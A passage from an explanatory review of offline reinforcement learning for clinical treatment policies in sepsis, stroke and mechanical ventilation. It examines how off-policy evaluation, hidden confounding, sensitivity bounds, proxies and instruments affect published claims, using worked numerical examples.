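| Reward long-term survival and final SOFA score | High fluid doses more often, in one version the highest level 40% of the time |
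| Summarise the history with a different network | Fluid more often |

The first effect has a plausible explanation. Too much fluid eventually harms the patient, and doctors tend to stop giving it once a patient has had a lot. Patients who are getting more fluid are therefore often those who have had little so far and can still benefit. If the state omits past treatment, the algorithm learns from these patients that more fluid is good for everyone. Lu and colleagues point out that all three earlier deep Q-network studies of sepsis left out past treatment.

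The last change is harder to explain, because the two networks, LSTM and GRU, are both standard ways to summarise a sequence, and nothing in medicine or statistics favours one of them here. The network also affected how other choices changed the results. For example, moving to four-hour steps led to more high vasopressor doses with the LSTM and more high fluid doses with the GRU.

Even with every setting fixed, the policy depended on the random seed used in training. Five runs of the starting version recommended noticeably different amounts of vasopressor, but their doubly robust values were similar. Either the choice of dose makes little difference to these patients, which would fit the null result of ARISE FLUIDS, or the estimate is too crude to detect the difference. In both cases, the estimate gives no good reason to prefer one of the five policies. A team that trained only once would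 have published one of them as the optimal policy without knowing that other runs recommended different doses.

Doctors would recognise some of the recommendations as wrong. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policies gave vasopressors five to seven times as often as doctors did. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both drugs, but the policies rarely did. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model had not fully adjusted for how ill the patients were, which would make high doses look harmful.

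One proposal is to look for situations in which policies trained with different settings all agree, then ask clinicians to assess those recommendations separately. This would produce a few specific hypotheses instead of a complete treatment policy. Requiring agreement would remove advice that depends on the choice of network, but the remaining recommendations could still be wrong, because the policies all learn from the same patients and could share the same bias.

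Checking the recommendations directly can also catch gross errors. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compares three algorithms and finds that all of them recommend more vasopressor when blood pressure is low and less when it is high. A policy that failed this test would be dangerous. But a simple rule based on blood pressure would also pass, so passing does not show that a learned policy improves on current care.

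### Reading a typical result

Many studies still report that a learned policy outperforms clinicians on every measure. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, Purwanti and Hasya Puspa Kasih (2026) trained a deep Q-network with a penalty for departing from clinicians' behaviour, then evaluated it on held-out patients.

| Estimator | Doctors | Learned policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
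| Weighted importance sampling | 8.60 | 9.18 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 17.76 | 18.42 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.50 | 17.80 | 0.30 |

The doctors' column is more informative than the gains because the value of the doctors' own policy can be calculated directly, as the average return in the records. Weighted importance sampling gives exactly that average, since every importance weight is 1 when the policy being evaluated is the doctors' own. Fitted Q-evaluation gives a value more than twice as high. If both methods used the same rewards and discounting, their estimates of the same quantity differ by 9.16 points, about 14 times the largest gain.

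The error would cancel when one policy's value is subtracted from the other's only if it were the same for both. It may not be, because fitted Q-evaluation is least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave, and the learned policy is more likely than the doctors to recommend those. An error about 7% larger for the learned policy would account for the whole gain.

The agreement of the three estimators adds little evidence, because all three use the same test patients and two rely on a similar Q-function. To judge such small gains, a reader would need to know how much the gains vary between training runs, how many patients account for most of the weight, and how a random policy scores on the same three measures. Purwanti and Hasya Puspa Kasih present the results as grounds for further testing in simulations or with new patients.

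Some recent work includes such checks. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, use the effective sample size to show when a policy has moved too far from clinicians' behaviour for importance sampling to be reliable. In their sepsis study, Pei and colleagues trained three fitted Q-evaluation models for each policy, independent of the Q-function that chose the treatments. This keeps that Q-function's errors from carrying directly into the policy's score, although models trained on the same patients can still make similar mistakes. The study also reports the effective sample size of the importance weights, which was so low for one policy that its weighted estimate is nearly worthless.

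*Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) trained policies on 5,000 MIMIC-III patients and compared them with random treatment on simulated courses that began from other patients' recorded conditions. Random treatment scored −8.27, well below the doctors and every learned policy, so the evaluation passes the test that Luo and colleagues' estimates failed. This shows that the evaluation can detect very bad treatment, but not that it can measure a small improvement on good treatment, which is what a new sepsis policy would offer.

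How much this uncertainty matters depends on how the policy will be used. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require stronger evidence. A doubtful estimate may be enough to suggest a question for a trial, but not to justify a system that sets a vasopressor dose.

### Moving a policy to another hospital

Many studies test a policy on patients from a different source, as Komorowski's team did when they trained the AI Clinician on records from Boston and tested it on records from the eRI hospitals. In *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, Choi, Oh and colleagues trained a policy on 16,744 admissions to tertiary hospitals and tested it on separate datasets. Such tests can show that a policy has learned patterns specific to one set of records,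 but they can't reveal a bias that both sets share.

Sometimes the second dataset comes from the same hospital. Ren and Liao trained two models on MIMIC-III and tested them on MIMIC-IV without retraining. They measured how far each model's recommendations shifted when they artificially changed its input. The score for the Medical Decision Transformer, the model that had lowered vasopressor doses as lactate rose, worsened to 0.10, while the more constrained model scored 0.01. Both datasets come from the same Boston hospital and overlap between 2008 and 2012, so some of the test patients may also have been in the training data, although Ren and Liao describe the test as external validation. The result is better evidence of how the models handle changes over time than of how they would perform at other hospitals.

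Pei and colleagues also included 571 patients from Peking University Third Hospital. They selected the American patients by the Sepsis-3 definition but used the Chinese hospital's own label for sepsis. A difference in results between the two sites could therefore reflect different treatment, different patients or a different definition of the disease. The Chinese sample is also small enough that a handful of patients can dominate the weighted estimates, as happened in the American data.

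Moving a policy to another department can be as hard as moving it to another hospital. Clinicians make many of the most important decisions about sepsis in the emergency department, before the patient reaches intensive care. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, including Komorowski, examined whether the AI Clinician could be used there. They were mainly concerned with whether emergency records contain enough data for such a model.

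The AI Clinician needs 48 variables to identify a patient's state. Intensive care staff measure many of these routinely, but a patient who arrived in the emergency department an hour ago may have had only a blood pressure reading and a few blood tests. The software must fill in the rest, and the filled-in values can put the patient in the wrong state.

Suppose that a vasopressor raises survival from 50% to 60% in patients with high lactate, both in intensive care and in the emergency department, and that a policy learned in intensive care gives the drug only to these patients. Everyone in intensive care has had a lactate test, so the policy treats all the patients with high lactate, and 60% survive. In the emergency department, half of the patients with high lactate have not been tested yet, and the software assumes that their lactate is normal. The policy leaves them untreated, so survival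 among all patients with high lactate is only 55% there, and half the drug's benefit is lost.

The patients differ too. The AI Clinician learned only from people admitted to intensive care, but emergency doctors also treat many patients who recover on an ordinary ward. Its advice about those patients is therefore based on how people ill enough to need intensive care responded to treatment.

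## Hidden differences between patients who were treated differently

Doctors give more treatment to patients who look sicker, and no hospital records everything that made them look sick. Treatment then appears harmful because the people who received it were more likely to die anyway. This bias, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication, is the one most likely to persist in a test at another hospital. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out that clinicians rely partly on what they see and on conversations with patients, information that is rarely recorded in a form an algorithm can use.

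### A helpful dose that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the record, but half are mildly ill and half severely ill. Compared with a low dose of a drug, a high dose lowers mortality from 10% to 5% in the mildly ill and from 50% to 45% in the severely ill. Doctors can tell the groups apart at the bedside, so they give the high dose to 20% of the mildly ill and 80% of the severely ill, and the low dose to everyone else.

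| | High dose | Died | Low dose | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| Severely ill | 400 | 180 | 100 | 50 |
| All, as the record shows them | 500 | 185 (37%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Mortality would be 25% if everyone received the high dose and 30% if everyone received the low dose. But in the record, 37% of the patients who received the high dose died, compared with 18% of those who received the low dose. An algorithm that learned from this record would recommend the low dose for everyone and predict 18% mortality. Actual mortality would be 30%, which is worse than the 27.5% the doctors achieved.

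The vasopressor example with merged states had the same kind of error, but the analyst could correct that one by putting severity back into the state. That isn't possible here because no column of the data records it.

Rhee found an apparent real case of this problem in the Korean stroke registry. Anticoagulants are a standard treatment for preventing strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. Yet among registry patients with the condition, those who received anticoagulants had about one more recurrent stroke per hundred patients than those who did not, even after adjustment for recorded characteristics. Rhee attributes the result to confounding by indication, because the treated patients had arrived with more severe strokes and only 527 untreated patients were available for comparison.

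Hidden differences can also make a treatment look better than it is. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) describes a doctor who prescribes an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients. These patients tend to do better on any drug, so records that omit wealth exaggerate the drug's benefit. An analyst who suspects a hidden factor may therefore not know whether to adjust the estimated benefit up or down.

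### Why more data and more caution do not help

With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the apparent harm of the high dose runs from about 14 to 24 percentage points. With a million patients, it would run from 18.8 to 19.2. The true effect is a benefit of five points, so adding patients only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

A better neural network would not help either, because its inputs are the same for every patient. Changing the estimator would not help. Half of the patients received each dose, so importance sampling gives every patient on the high dose a weight of 2 and estimates 37% mortality if everyone received it. Fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust estimator also give 37%.

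Conservative learning protects against treatments with few records, but each dose here has 500. Batch-constrained Q-learning would allow both doses, and so would safe policy improvement with any reasonable minimum count. Conservative Q-learning would narrow the gap between the doses' estimated values but still rank the low dose first. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, explain that the usual caution in offline learning depends on statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more data, while uncertainty about hidden causes does not. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) therefore estimates the uncertainty about hidden causes separately and makes the algorithm account for it during training.

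The error can be large even with plentiful data, as Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021) showed with a small simulation in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*. They generated 10,000 courses of 100 steps each, in which the action depended on a hidden state, and then evaluated a policy of acting at random.

| How often the recorded action matched the hidden state | True value | Standard estimate |
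|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.94 | 7.00 |
| 50% (no confounding) | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| 25% | 5.03 | 3.01 |

The standard estimate was accurate only when the action was unrelated to the hidden state. Otherwise it was about 40% too high or too low, depending on the direction of the relationship.

### How the error grows over repeated decisions

In the dosing example, 80% of the patients who received the high dose were severely ill. Suppose that doctors choose the dose again every four hours, severity stays the same, and doctors keep giving the high dose to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill, independently each time. Those who receive it every time are even more likely to be severely ill. If the whole course has the same effect as the single dose did, the record shows:

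| Decisions | Severely ill among those always given the high dose | Mortality, always high | Mortality, always low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 37% | 18% |
| 2 | 94% | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 44% | 11% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 45% | 10% |
| True values | 50% | 25% | 30% |

After five decisions, the comparison is almost entirely between severely ill patients on the high dose and mildly ill patients on the low dose. The apparent harm has grown from 19 points to 35.

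Namkoong and colleagues use a similar example to show that even weak confounding can mislead off-policy evaluation. In it, the treatment does nothing and the hidden factor alone determines the outcome. Suppose doctors treat patients with the factor 55% of the time and those without it 45% of the time. Even the doctors would find this preference hard to notice. Over 18 decisions, though, patients with the factor are $(0.55/0.45)^{18} \approx 37$ times as likely as those without it to be treated at every step. Off-policy evaluation would credit the treatment with the resulting difference in outcomes, even with unlimited data.

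### Bounds on how wrong the estimate can be

If a hidden factor could have any amount of influence on doctors, the records would say very little about a new policy. Researchers can instead assume a limit on that influence and calculate the best and worst values that the data allow. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a limit called the marginal sensitivity model. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the probability of a treatment given the recorded state, and $\mu(a \mid s,u)$ the probability given the hidden factor $u$ as well. The model assumes that

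$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\mu(a \mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\mu(a \mid s,u))}{\mu(a \mid s)\,/\,(1-\mu(a \mid s))} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

Knowing the hidden factor can therefore multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most $\Gamma$. A value of 1 means no confounding. In the dosing example, the odds of the high dose are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 for the severely ill, and 1 to 4 for the mildly ill, so the correct $\Gamma$ is 4.

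The bound follows from the importance weights. The correct weight for a treated patient is $1/\mu(a \mid s,u)$. The analyst does not know it, but under the model it must lie between

$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\mu(a \mid s)}-1\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 1+\Gamma\left(\frac{1}{\mu(a \mid s)}-1\right).$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\Gamma = 4$, each weight is between 1.25 and 5. The 500 patients on the high dose must together represent all 1,000, so in the most extreme cases 100 of them have a weight of 5 and 400 have a weight of 1.25. To get the highest possible mortality, the analyst gives the large weights to 100 of the 185 patients who died, which makes 100 × 5 + 85 × 1.25 = 606 deaths per thousand. To get the lowest, the analyst gives the large weights to survivors, which leaves 185 × 1.25 = 231 deaths. The same calculation for the low dose completes the table:

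| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Mortality if everyone gets the high dose | Mortality if everyone gets the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 18% |
| 2 | 27.8–52.8% | 13.5–27.0% |
| 4 | 23.1–60.6% | 11.3–45.0% |
| True values | 25% | 30% |

With the correct $\Gamma$, both ranges contain the true values, but they overlap too much to show which dose is better. If an analyst assumed a $\Gamma$ of 2, the ranges would not overlap, and the analyst would wrongly conclude, with more confidence than before, that the low dose is better even after allowing for confounding. The ranges first touch at a $\Gamma$ of about 2.06, and the record does not show whether the true $\Gamma$ is above or below that.

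Published values of $\Gamma$ are not always comparable. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds of treatment between two patients with different hidden factors, while Kallus and Zhou compare one patient with the average. On Namkoong and colleagues' scale, the same dosing example has a $\Gamma$ of 16.

Some methods also use such bounds to choose a policy. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derive an estimator for the narrowest bounds the assumptions allow and prove that it leads to the policy with the best worst case. In the dosing example, that policy may still be the wrong one. With a $\Gamma$ of 4, the worst case is 60.6% mortality for the high dose and 45.0% for the low dose, so it would choose the low dose. Hess and colleagues also consider the aim of improving on current care. Neither dose is certain to have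 lower mortality than the doctors' 27.5%, so an algorithm with that aim would leave the decision to the doctors, which is safer here.

### Choosing the limit and the hidden factor's behaviour

$\Gamma$ cannot be estimated from the data, so Namkoong and colleagues suggest choosing it by asking the doctors who made the decisions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. In lung cancer prevention, for example, an unrecorded factor is unlikely to matter more than whether the patient smokes. This reasoning is weaker in intensive care, where a doctor's overall impression of a patient may matter more than any single measurement.

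*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) tries to estimate the strength of confounding instead. In a sepsis simulator that hid each patient's diabetes status, ignoring the confounding gave inaccurate values, especially for diabetic patients. The estimated strength worked well for them but was too high for patients without diabetes, so the method understated the possible benefit of better treatment. The results are averages over only ten simulated patient courses.

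When there are several decisions, an analyst must also assume something about how the hidden factor behaves. Namkoong and colleagues study the case in which it affects only one decision. They argue that this is plausible for antibiotics on arrival, because an undiagnosed condition such as heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, while later care follows protocols based on recorded measurements. In their sepsis simulator, patients with better prospects were more likely to get antibiotics at the first step, so standard evaluation exaggerated the drugs' benefit. With confounding of strength 5 on their scale, their bounds showed that immediate antibiotics were better until the assumed strength reached 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides the weights by $\Gamma$, failed at 1.75.

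Bounds can also expose a false result. The same team also simulated speech therapy for autistic children, and standard evaluation rated the worse of two treatment plans higher. The bounds showed that modest confounding could explain that plan's apparent advantage.

The one-decision assumption does not suit fluids and vasopressors, because doctors reassess a patient's appearance at every dose. Namkoong and colleagues also report that estimation became difficult beyond ten steps, and a three-day sepsis record has 18 steps.

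Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every decision, but they assume that earlier treatment does not affect the hidden factor. That factor could be a fixed trait, such as income, or something that arises independently at each step. They warn that without this assumption, the bounds might have to widen exponentially with the number of decisions. They tested the method on a random walk and a small grid, not on patient data.

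Bruns-Smith and Zhou require that the hidden factor depend on the past only through the recorded state, which rules out a persistent trait that the record misses. This requirement has the advantage of being partly testable. Under some technical conditions, it holds if the recorded states satisfy the Markov property, so analysts can check whether earlier history helps to predict the next state. If earlier history helps, they can add earlier measurements to the state. If the test still fails and the main worry is a lasting hidden trait, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their bounds and recommend collecting better measurements. They illustrate the method on MIMIC-III sepsis data.

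A sepsis patient's hidden severity probably violates both versions, because it persists from one step to the next and treatment changes it. Kallus and Zhou recommend using such analyses to guide further data collection or a randomised trial, not to replace either.

### E-values

An E-value turns the question round and gives the strength of confounding needed to explain an observed association. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced it in 2017. If RR is the ratio of the risks in the two groups,

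$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

In the dosing example, the risk ratio is 37/18 = 2.06, so the E-value is 3.5. To account for all the apparent harm, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 3.5 with both the dose and death. Severe illness is strong enough, because it is four times as common among patients on the high dose as among the rest and raises mortality at least fivefold.

An E-value of 3.5 means that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to explain away the result, which might reassure a reader who saw only the record. The E-value doesn't show whether such a factor exists. The formula also uses a risk ratio from a single comparison between two groups, and the value of a policy over many decisions has no obvious risk ratio.

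### Using indirect signs of the hidden condition

An analyst may be able to do better than bounds if the record contains proxies, which are imperfect signs of the hidden factor. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the patient's true state is hidden and the record holds only observations that depend on it. Tennenholtz and colleagues showed that observations from before and after a given moment can serve as two separate proxies for the state at that moment.

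Suppose the records of the 1,000 patients contain two such signs, an early one and a late one, both noted before the dose. Each appears in 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones, and the two are independent among patients of the same severity.

| Dose | Early sign | Patients | Late sign present | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | 340 | 76.5% | 42.6% |
| High | Absent | 160 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
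| Low | Present | 160 | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Low | Absent | 340 | 23.5% | 12.4% |

Adding both signs to the state is not enough. A standard analysis would then estimate 31% mortality for the high dose and 24% for the low dose, because patients with the same signs can still differ in severity. Shi and colleagues use a bridge function instead, which assigns a score to each value of the late sign. For the high dose, let the score be $b_1$ when the sign is present and $b_0$ when it is absent. The average score must match the death rate in both early-sign groups:

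$$0.765\,b_1 + 0.235\,b_0 = 0.426, \qquad 0.5\,b_1 + 0.5\,b_0 = 0.25.$$

The solution is $b_1 = 0.583$ and $b_0 = -0.083$. The average of these scores within each hidden group equals that group's mortality under the high dose, although the scores themselves are not death rates and one is negative. For the severely ill, the average is 0.8 × 0.583 − 0.2 × 0.083 = 45%. The analyst can calculate overall mortality without knowing who was severely ill. The late sign appears in half of all patients, so if everyone received the high dose, mortality would be (0.583 − 0.083)/2 = 25%, which is correct. The same steps for the low dose give scores of 0.633 and −0.033 and the correct mortality of 30%.

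Shi and colleagues extended this approach to continuous measurements and long sequences of decisions. In their simulation, the true value was 4.94; their method gave an estimate of 5.01, and the standard method gave 7.00.

The calculation works only if the late sign is more common in one early-sign group than in the other. If it were equally common in both, the two equations would have no unique solution, and if the frequencies were close, small sampling errors would produce large errors in the scores. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that the first problem arises when the hidden state changes independently from one step to the next, because the earlier observation then carries no information about the current state. Each sign must also have at least as many possible values as the hidden factor, so two yes-or-no signs could not separate three levels of severity.

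*Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) adds that the sign used to predict the outcome must reflect the hidden state without being a result of the treatment. Many intensive care measurements fail this test. Blood pressure, for example, responds to the last vasopressor dose within minutes. Lactate is a problem for a different reason. It reflects severity, but doctors also act on the result directly, so it affects the dose. Such measurements belong in the state, and the analyst has to find other signs that doctors did not act on. The analyst cannot confirm mathematically that those signs capture everything the doctors noticed.

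### Instruments

An instrument is something that affects which treatment a patient receives but has no other connection to the outcome. A hospital's prescribing habits are a common candidate. Suppose a second hospital admits the same mix of patients as the first, but gives the high dose to 70% of them instead of 50%, and its mortality is 26.5% instead of 27.5%. Dividing the one-point fall in mortality by the 20-point rise in treatment gives the correct benefit of five points, without any information about severity.

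The method is very sensitive to other differences between the hospitals. If better nursing at the second hospital saved one more patient in every hundred, its mortality would be 25.5% and the estimated benefit would double to ten points. Rhee tried this kind of instrument for anticoagulants in 6,458 stroke patients with atrial fibrillation. Hospitals' prescribing rates strongly predicted which patients received the drugs, but patients at high- and low-prescribing hospitals differed significantly in 10 of 28 checks. Rhee concluded that the rates probably reflected other hospital practices that affected recovery, and did not interpret the estimate as causal.

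Instruments are even harder to find for repeated decisions. A hospital's preference for vasopressors might explain which patients start the drug, but each later dose also depends on how the patient responded. A sepsis analysis would therefore need an instrument that affects those later doses too.

### Combining records from different hospitals

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, October 2026) addresses hidden confounding and differences between hospitals together. Its method is designed for cases in which no single dataset is enough. For example, one source might contain a valid instrument and another might contain useful proxies, while the hospital that will use the policy has different patients from both.

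In the dosing example, the first hospital's scores can also work at a new hospital. Suppose only 20% of the new hospital's patients are severely ill, but the drug and the two signs behave as before. The late sign then appears in 32% of patients. With the first hospital's scores, estimated mortality is 0.32 × 0.583 − 0.68 × 0.083 = 13% on the high dose and 18% on the low dose. Both estimates are correct, and the only new data they require is the frequency of the late sign at the new hospital.

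In the full method, the analyst draws a causal diagram and marks the parts that may differ between datasets. A set of rules then determines whether the available sources are enough to calculate the treatment's effect at the new hospital. If they are, the algorithm estimates bridge functions and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with the remaining statistical uncertainty. For single decisions with simple linear models, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. The version for repeated decisions assumes linear functions and normally distributed changes in the patient's condition.

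That worst case covers uncertainty from limited data, but not a mistake in the diagram. If the late sign were more common at the new hospital only because its nurses recorded it more carefully, the calculation in the example would give the wrong mortality for both doses. Liao and colleagues support their theory with numerical experiments, so researchers still have to show that hospital databases contain the instruments and proxies the method needs.

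### An apparent gain in 44,894 stroke patients

Rhee's stroke study (August 2026) shows how a policy can pass the usual checks even when its apparent benefit comes from differences in patients' prognoses. Rhee used data on 44,894 patients admitted after a 2018 change in national guidelines, drawn from a registry of 129,033 records from 20 large South Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

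The main outcome was the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward was the negative of this score divided by six, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. Some versions also penalised early worsening, defined as a rise of at least four points on a stroke severity scale within 72 hours.

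Rhee tested five families of algorithm: conservative Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, a decision transformer and plain imitation of the doctors. Rhee also used 14 rewards, but did not try every algorithm with every reward. With the same reward for all five families, none showed a clear gain over the doctors. The main tests of the rewards used only conservative Q-learning, with one penalty setting.

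To remove baseline prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 characteristics, none of them treatments. The model explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The adjusted reward scored patients by how much better or worse they did than predicted. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way. Fitted Q-evaluation then gave these gains over the doctors:

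| Penalty for early worsening | Original outcome | Outcome with prognosis removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 (p = 0.048) | +0.0033 (p = 0.132) |
| Original | +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) | −0.0065 |
| With prognosis removed | – | +0.0025 (p = 0.291) |

The most convincing gain, +0.0101, fell to +0.0025 after both adjustments and was no longer statistically significant. Even a gain of 0.0101 equals only 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, and Rhee takes one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

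The table also includes the study's factorial test, which varies two parts of the reward separately to see which produces the gain. Removing prognosis from the outcome lowered the estimate by 0.0101 on average (p = 0.001), which matches the average of the falls in the first two rows, 0.0036 and 0.0166. The fall was significantly larger when the reward included the penalty. Rhee's explanation is that patients who arrive with severe strokes are more likely both to worsen early and to have poor outcomes, so adding the penalty counts the same prognosis twice.

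Rhee summarises the test by attributing 218.6% of the change to confounding in the outcome. The percentage exceeds 100 because adjusting the outcome alone lowered the estimate to −0.0065, and adjusting the penalty as well raised it to +0.0025. The percentage is better treated as evidence that the estimate depends heavily on the reward than as a measure of how much confounding there was.

In theory, removing baseline prognosis should not change a fixed policy's gain over the doctors' policy. Prognosis at admission is the same whichever treatment follows, so subtracting it lowers the value of both policies equally. The change must therefore have come from errors in the evaluation, from a different policy learned on the new reward, or from some other change, such as the omission of the death penalty and the recovery bonus from the adjusted outcome.

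A second comparison by Rhee avoids that complication by using the Rankin score without those extras for 35,744 patients with outcomes after one year. The gain was +0.0133 (p = 0.001) when outcomes were measured against the average patient, but fell to −0.0004 (p = 0.843) when they were measured against each patient's own prognosis. This supports Rhee's conclusion that the original gain was not a reliable sign of better treatment.

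However, the adjustment cannot remove bias from hidden severity. In the dosing example, all 1,000 patients have the same predicted mortality, so subtracting it leaves the false 19-point difference unchanged. Rhee's method adjusts for recorded severity that the evaluation had failed to separate from treatment.

### What the usual checks reported

The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only a very strong hidden factor could explain it. Rhee argues that E-values don't capture the problem here, because they concern hidden causes of treatment and outcome, whereas recorded prognosis entered through the reward. But the calculation also inflated the number. It divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential to get a risk ratio, so the same gain would have a higher E-value if it were estimated more precisely. With other reasonable choices of standard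 error, the E-value was 36 or 302. The usual conversion for continuous outcomes divides by the spread of the outcome between patients instead, which would give an E-value of about 1.2. Rhee acknowledges that dividing by the standard error is non-standard and probably overstates the result.

Rhee also suggests that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 if they came from Q-values as inflated as those in the stroke data, which were 5 to 131 times the fitted Q-evaluation estimates. The smaller gains assume the largest factor, 131, whereas a factor of 5 would give gains of 0.02 to 0.06. The correction does not apply to the three papers behind the comparison, because Rhee's own review finds that two of them, including the one on the AI Clinician, used weighted importance sampling and the third used matching. Their estimates have other problems, however.

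Rhee also checked whether adjusting for prognosis had removed a real benefit. If doctors choose treatments partly from recorded characteristics, a model that predicts outcomes from those characteristics will attribute some of the treatment's effect to them. When Rhee added known effects to artificial outcomes, the adjusted analysis recovered 74% to 77% of their size, and a theoretical calculation showed a loss of at most 27%. Correcting for that loss raises the estimate from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still very small. Both checks concern statins and assume that the drug works equally well for everyone.

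The study uses data from one registry of hospitals that follow treatment guidelines closely, so a learned policy has little room to improve care. It also provides little evidence about long sequences of decisions, because 98.3% of the patient measurements did not change between the two steps. Patients with missing outcomes had more severe strokes on average than those in the analysis. Rhee, the sole author, works for JLK, a company that develops medical AI. Other researchers need the registry's approval to obtain the patient data needed to check the results.

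## Learned policies for ventilation, insulin and diuretics

Some treatments involve simpler decisions than sepsis dosing, or outcomes that appear sooner. Giving a diuretic can be a daily yes-or-no decision, and insulin's effect shows in the next blood glucose reading. Setting a ventilator, however, is much like dosing in sepsis.

### VentAI

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone, but poor settings can injure the lungs. Doctors choose the tidal volume (the size of each breath, in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight), the share of oxygen in the air, and the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which keeps the lungs partly inflated between breaths.

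Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, applied a method much like the AI Clinician's to these three settings. They took 11,943 courses of ventilation from MIMIC-III, split as much as 72 hours of each into four-hour steps, and used 44 measurements to cluster the steps into 650 states. Each setting had seven levels, giving 343 combinations. Their system, VentAI, used Q-learning with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death.

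The data are very sparse for so many choices. The test set contains 36,225 decisions and is a fifth of the MIMIC-III data, so the training set, which is three-fifths, has about 109,000. That is one decision for every two state-treatment pairs, whereas the AI Clinician had about ten per pair.

The headline result is an estimated value of 83.3 in MIMIC-III and 84.1 in eICU, compared with 51.1 for the doctors. The doctors' figure is too low. The paper reports that its best policy scored 40.9 points above the doctors' estimated value on the MIMIC-III test set, but only 20.9 points above their observed results, so the care in the records must have scored about 71. Measured against 71, the headline gain in MIMIC-III falls from 32 points to 12. Even 12 points would mean six fewer deaths per hundred patients, which is a very large effect for a change in ventilator settings.

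VentAI's estimated value comes from weighted importance sampling, which relies on patients whose doctors made the same choices as VentAI. Its tidal volumes differed so much from the doctors' that the two must have disagreed on that setting alone in at least 42% of decisions. If agreement were independent from step to step, fewer than one of the 2,443 test courses would be expected to match for 15 steps. Agreement probably persists within a patient, which would raise the number, but the estimate must still rest on a few unusual patients.

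Peine and colleagues also describe two patients who died, one of them aged 82, whom VentAI would have treated differently. They report returns of +96 and +98 for its settings, which would mean survival chances of about 98% and 99%. No record can show that these settings would have saved the patients.

Some of VentAI's advice is better supported than its estimated value. It chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg three times as often as the doctors did and never exceeded 15 mL/kg, in line with guidelines that recommend small breaths. But hospitals already had those guidelines. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and Peine and colleagues expect a smaller gain over current care, which is closer to VentAI's advice. Their strongest test, on eICU patients, was also retrospective.

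### DeepVent

In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) kept the 343 combinations but replaced the clusters with a neural network and used conservative Q-learning. They trained the system, DeepVent, on MIMIC-III with a reward of 1 for survival to 90 days and −1 for death. One version added a small reward at each step for changes in a modified APACHE II score, which measures how far a patient's condition is from normal.

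| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.502 |
| Imitation of doctors | 0.572 |
| DeepVent, reward for survival only | 0.729 |
| DeepVent, with step-by-step reward | 0.743 |

The doctors' value is the average return in the records, and the other three values are estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. A policy that imitates the doctors should score about the same as they do, but this one scored 0.07 higher, which is more than a quarter of DeepVent's advantage. Imitation may have removed some of the doctors' occasional mistakes, or the estimator may score every policy too high.

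Another result suggests that fitted Q-evaluation can overestimate returns. For a double Q-network trained on the same data, it gave average values above 1, the highest possible return, and the excess was larger for patients with extreme measurements. Kondrup and colleagues take DeepVent's values below 1 as a sign that it avoids overestimation, but values below 1 can also be too high.

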